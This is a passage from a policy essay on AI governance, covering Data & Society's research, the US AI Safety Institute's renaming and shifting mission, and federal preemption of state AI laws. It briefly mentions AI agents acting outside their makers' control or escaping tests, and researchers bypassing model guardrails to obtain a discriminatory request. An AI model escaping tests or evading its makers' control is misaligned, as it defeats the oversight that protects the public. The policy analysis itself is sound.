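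Chen and Metcalf's three questions for policymakers are more usable: what systems surround the technology, what problem can it actually solve, and what inequalities of power are involved? To address the first, a companion sheet from Data & Society (2024) recommends adding ongoing evaluations of real-world use to technical audits. An agency could require these evaluations in a contract that sets dates and lists the groups the vendor must study.

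### "Troubling translation"

An agency with the right experts may still ignore their findings. Oduro took up this problem with Alice Marwick and Charley Johnson of Data & Society and Erie Meyer of Georgetown University in *Troubling translation*, published in the journal *Internet Policy Review* in November 2025. They criticize the common call for researchers to simply "translate" their insights into policy, because it overlooks how complicated policymaking is. Using two case studies, they argue that meaningful relationships, not just translation, are key to making sociotechnical research part of AI governance.

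This changes the emphasis of the 2024 brief, which itself translates research into a summary and recommendations for officials. If the later article is right, even a well-written brief will achieve little without relationships with the people who could act on it. The hiring recommendation holds up best, because a social scientist inside an agency works with its decision-makers every day. A purchasing rule or a technical standard may need more support, since officials who have never worked with such researchers might treat a sociotechnical evaluation as routine paperwork.

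Johnson and Meyer, who co-wrote the brief, have experience with this kind of work. Johnson, according to his Data & Society profile, previously led the institute's Public Technology Leadership Collaborative, which connects more than 500 researchers, practitioners and government leaders. Meyer is on its steering committee and was chief technologist at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In Data & Society's *Public Technology Leadership Collaborative*, she says the network's relationships made a "night and day" difference. Her experience is relevant evidence, though she helps run the network.

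Relying on relationships has drawbacks too. Companies can usually spend more time with officials than researchers can. When an official changes jobs, a researcher also has to start again with the successor, whereas a contract clause stays in force.

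## The US AI Safety Institute and the federal changes of 2025

The 2024 brief called for social scientists to help write standards at the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up within NIST in November 2023. Oduro was well placed to press for this because she managed Data & Society's involvement in the institute, according to her earlier profile at the organization. In June 2025, after the Trump administration had renamed the institute and changed its mission, she published her account of how the effort had gone.

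In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) traced the problem to the public workshop NIST held in November 2023 to launch the institute. NIST proposed several working groups there, including Society and Technology, which would have worked on standards and on applying NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to reducing AI's harms. Oduro asked for every group to address civil society's concerns, because bias and discrimination also matter in evaluating and red teaming models and in handling synthetic content. By her account, NIST did not act on this, and the Society and Technology group became Safety & Security.

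Her request would have had practical effects. For example, testers checking whether a chatbot will help someone harass a former partner might write every prompt in standard English. They could miss failures that appear only in other dialects, and a separate group on society might never see the prompts. Oduro does not report NIST's reason for the change. Officials may have rejected her idea or thought the other groups already covered it.

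### The renaming as CAISI

President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center would be industry's main contact in the government. It would look for security threats in American and foreign AI systems, compare their capabilities, and oppose foreign rules that it considered a burden on American companies.

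Oduro wants AI safety work to include bias and discrimination. She does not oppose testing AI for security threats, but she objects to narrowing safety work to national security and the interests of industry. She wrote that this narrower focus directs research away from "AI's most documented harms" and leaves workers, women, children, people of color and LGBTQ+ people exposed. Britain had made a similar change a few months earlier, when it renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias.

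Oduro said that getting the views of academics and civil society into NIST's work had been "an uphill battle" under Biden too. She also thought it naive to pretend that the institute was never meant to project American power.

The month after her article appeared, the administration told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework. The Society and Technology group would have helped organizations use that framework.

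Oduro was right about the center's subject matter. Slides from NIST (2026) list its priorities as spreading AI through the economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, and keeping American systems secure. None of them concerns discrimination. But she was too pessimistic when she wrote that the government's interest in collaborating on AI safety was over. According to NIST, the center has since worked with its British counterpart and signed a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined. NIST has also announced a consortium with six task groups on measurement and evaluation, although its focus is "AI innovation and adoption".

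### Whether bias belongs in safety work

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023) that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the "current and potential dangers" of advanced AI. They thought the technical research agenda was inadequate and observed that big AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. A federal advisory committee similarly recommended that the institute address broader societal concerns along with model engineering, according to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024).

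The argument became more specific in 2024, in a dispute over the institute's draft guidance to help developers prevent people from misusing powerful models. The draft covered weapons, cyberattacks, deception, and sexual images of children or of adults who had not consented. It excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination, which is a model's tendency to state falsehoods. In a joint comment that cites Oduro's brief with Kneese, the civil liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and Data & Society (2024) asked the institute to include all three.

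They argued first that people can misuse a model to discriminate. Researchers had bypassed the guardrails of some models and got them to answer a request for a video game that rewards violence against minorities. They also argued that the harms covered in the draft do not affect everyone equally. Sexual images made without consent disproportionately target women and LGBTQ+ people, and automated data filters often remove a disproportionate share of images of LGBTQ+ people. A tool for detecting fake sexual images could have a similar flaw.

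A developer who checks only the overall detection rate would miss that flaw and think the tool works well for everyone. Suppose a tenth of the fakes show LGBTQ+ people, and the tool catches 70% of those and 98% of the rest. Its overall detection rate would still be about 95%.

This is a good reason to test for bias wherever it affects how well a safeguard works, but it is less useful for the problems in Oduro's earlier papers. An employer who relies on a biased hiring tool is usually using it as intended, so guidance on misuse would not cover that case even if it mentioned discrimination.

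### The case for concentrating on severe risks

Frontier risk means severe harm that the most capable AI models might cause or enable, such as large cyberattacks or loss of human control. Events in 2026 have strengthened the case for a government body that specializes in this risk. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), there were more and more reports of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, acting outside their makers' control. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared alongside news that Anthropic had revealed a fourth AI hacking incident.

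The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, had asked the government to prepare for problems like these. Its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) welcomed the draft guidance on misuse but said that developers would also need guidance on accidents and on misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Rules against misuse are designed for cases with a malicious user, but an agent may break out of a test without one. MIRI and Data & Society both found the draft too narrow, for different reasons.

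Testing for severe risks also requires unusual staff and access. To find out whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon, the government needs chemists, sometimes classified information, and access to the model before its public release. The center's current mission includes voluntary testing agreements with developers and joint work with the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Civil rights agencies mostly act on complaints after someone has been harmed, which is too late in the case of a chemical attack.

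Discrimination already has its own laws and agencies, while loss of control over AI has neither, so in principle it makes sense for the institute to focus on loss of control and leave discrimination to the civil rights agencies. But this depends on those agencies doing their part, and the 2025 order on disparate impact discourages them from doing so. Oduro's objection is therefore stronger as a criticism of the whole government than of one small office at NIST.

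### Money, attention and shared tools

The center has a small budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News. If each employee costs $250,000, a ten-person team working on discrimination would use a quarter of that budget. Oduro's 2023 request would have cost less, since it asked existing groups to broaden their work. It would still have taken some of their time, and testers who have only a few weeks with a model before its release can't test everything.

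OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. More funding would ease the competition between the two agendas, but a larger budget spent entirely on weapons and hacking would not help the people Oduro is concerned about.

Some of the tools would serve both agendas, including the measurement of "uplift", or how much an AI system adds to what people can do without it. NIST is taking public comments on draft guidance on measuring it until February 22, 2027. A simple way to measure uplift is to give two groups of volunteers the same task. If 10 out of 100 people complete a laboratory procedure with a search engine and 25 out of 100 complete it with an AI model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. This is an experiment on people, so it requires the skills that Oduro and Kneese wanted agencies to hire for. The same design could show whether a benefits chatbot helps claimants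 fill in a form correctly, and whether it helps some groups less than others.

Data & Society took part in a September 2024 meeting with the institute's staff at which participants suggested standard forms for reporting AI harms and a shared database for independent researchers, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024). One database could hold reports of both an AI agent escaping from a test and a person's benefits being wrongly stopped. A company would find the escape in its own logs, but the claimant or her lawyer would probably report the benefits error. The company might also need to keep its report secret until it had fixed a security flaw, while the claimant would want hers made public.

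Both sides also need testers who are independent of the developer. According to the Federation of American Scientists, safety claims still rest on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they select. Its *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new body to accredit and fund evaluators. Oduro, Singh and Metcalf suggested pooled funding for audits in 2023 for much the same reason.

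### The center in late 2026

The center has continued to test models. By June 2026 it had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The center has changed its name again and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Hendrix's *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (2026) describes Trump's campaign to replace the term "AI" with "SI".

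The center has no permanent leader. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In August, members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular AI systems. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had since become involved in supervising the center, and that center officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the center could change or suppress findings to please the industry, while others hope that a closer link to the president will bring it more money.

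By early December, NIST had published the center's practices for responding to incidents during AI training and evaluation, as well as the draft on uplift. Those documents are guidance for developers and testers, and they do not replace the missing reports, which gave the public information about specific systems. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but had not released it when CBS News reported on it in September. Such secrecy is bad for both agendas, because neither a security researcher nor a hospital deciding whether to buy a model can check unpublished results.

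### The statement to the House Oversight Committee

Two days after Lutnick renamed the institute, Data & Society sent Congress a statement about a different problem, the government's own use of AI. Its research director, Alice Marwick, and policy director, Brian Chen, submitted it, and it lists Oduro among three colleagues who assisted. Marwick and Chen (2025), in *Data & Society Statement for the Record*, made three points to the House Oversight Committee:

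- The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office associated with Elon Musk, was breaking federal law and threatening privacy by gaining access to sensitive government data.
- A rush to deploy untested AI would damage public services and leave people without recourse.
- The committee should make agencies follow the government's own rules for buying and using AI.

On the first point, they listed 14 lawsuits alleging privacy violations at eight agencies. The lawsuits show only that the legality was in dispute. They also argued that, however the courts rule, people may become less honest if agencies combine their records, because people give accurate information to the tax authorities or the census partly because they expect it to stay there.

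Marwick and Chen's recent example for the second point was GSAi, a chatbot that the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, gave to its staff. It grew from 150 to 1,500 users within a month, then jumped to 13,000 in a single day. They reported problems with data security and with fitting the tool into existing work, while the agency was also laying off staff and cutting other software. The user figures don't measure how much harm the rollout did.

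Their older example was Indiana, which signed a $1 billion contract to automate access to public benefits and canceled it in 2009. Marwick and Chen wrote that more than a million residents had wrongly lost or been refused food stamps, Medicaid or cash benefits, an increase of 54% over three years. Those figures do not fit together well, because if a million denials was 54% more than before, the earlier total was about 650,000. The new system would then account for roughly 350,000 additional denials, some of which may have been correct.

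The statement's claims about AI's errors are out of date. Marwick and Chen described AI as "error-laden, biased, inaccurate, and dysfunctional", especially when it wasn't carefully built for a narrow purpose. General-purpose models have since become far more capable, including at tasks they weren't designed for. Marwick and Chen cited failures of older systems, such as Michigan's fraud detector and a New York City chatbot that advised businesses to break the law. Their claim that machines cannot replicate human expertise is also much too broad now.

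Their argument about redress has held up better, because it does not depend on the error rate. Even if a better model cuts the share of wrong decisions from 10% to 1%, an agency that decides a million cases a year will still give 10,000 people a wrong decision. Those people may find it harder to win an appeal, since officials will have learned that the system is nearly always right. Indiana's problems also predate modern AI, which suggests that a faulty process can do a lot of damage with fairly simple technology.

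In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memo M-25-21 to replace Biden's rules on federal agencies' use of AI. Marwick and Chen praised the Trump administration's new guidance on AI use and purchasing as "well-aligned" with the need to define a system's purpose, test it and assess its risks before the government relies on it. The memo requires agencies to assess a high-impact system's likely effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties before deploying it. Agencies must also monitor the system, train staff, provide human oversight, offer remedies or appeals, and consider feedback from users and the public.

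That is close to what Oduro and her colleagues had been asking for since 2021, and in some ways it goes further than AB 13 did. But the memo covers only federal agencies, and their chief AI officers can waive some of the requirements. It also calls for agencies to plan for "unlawful discrimination", which may mean less in practice under the same order. Marwick and Chen asked the committee to make agencies regularly demonstrate that they comply.

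### Federal override of state laws

As federal policy moved away from Oduro's goals, the states became more important to her work. The administration and its allies in Congress have tried to limit what states can do. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision.

Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. California had the most to lose because it had passed more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). An executive order cannot itself cancel a state law, as Alan Butler of the Electronic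 Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has repeatedly pointed out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state law.

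Pressure may have led Colorado to replace its 2024 AI act, even though the legal authority behind that pressure was doubtful. The act required companies to assess high-risk systems for discrimination. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based mainly on notifying people. EPIC said the change removed important safety and testing requirements. Other states kept passing AI laws. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counted 109 new ones by July 1, slightly behind the previous year's pace.

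Congress could override state laws with much firmer authority. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The bill, now called the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed changing it to override only weaker state laws. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, hopes they will pay more attention to consumer protection (Dille, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, 2026).

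The bill would leave many of the laws Oduro has worked on or studied in place. It exempts state purchasing, which was the basis of AB 13, and rules for organizations that use AI, such as employers with hiring software. It also preserves laws that apply to everyone, including civil rights law. A state law that makes developers pay for outside audits of bias would be at greater risk. Under the original wording, a court might decide that such a law imposes a new auditing duty and strike it down. Under Trahan's version, somebody would first have to decide whether the state law protects people better than the federal one.
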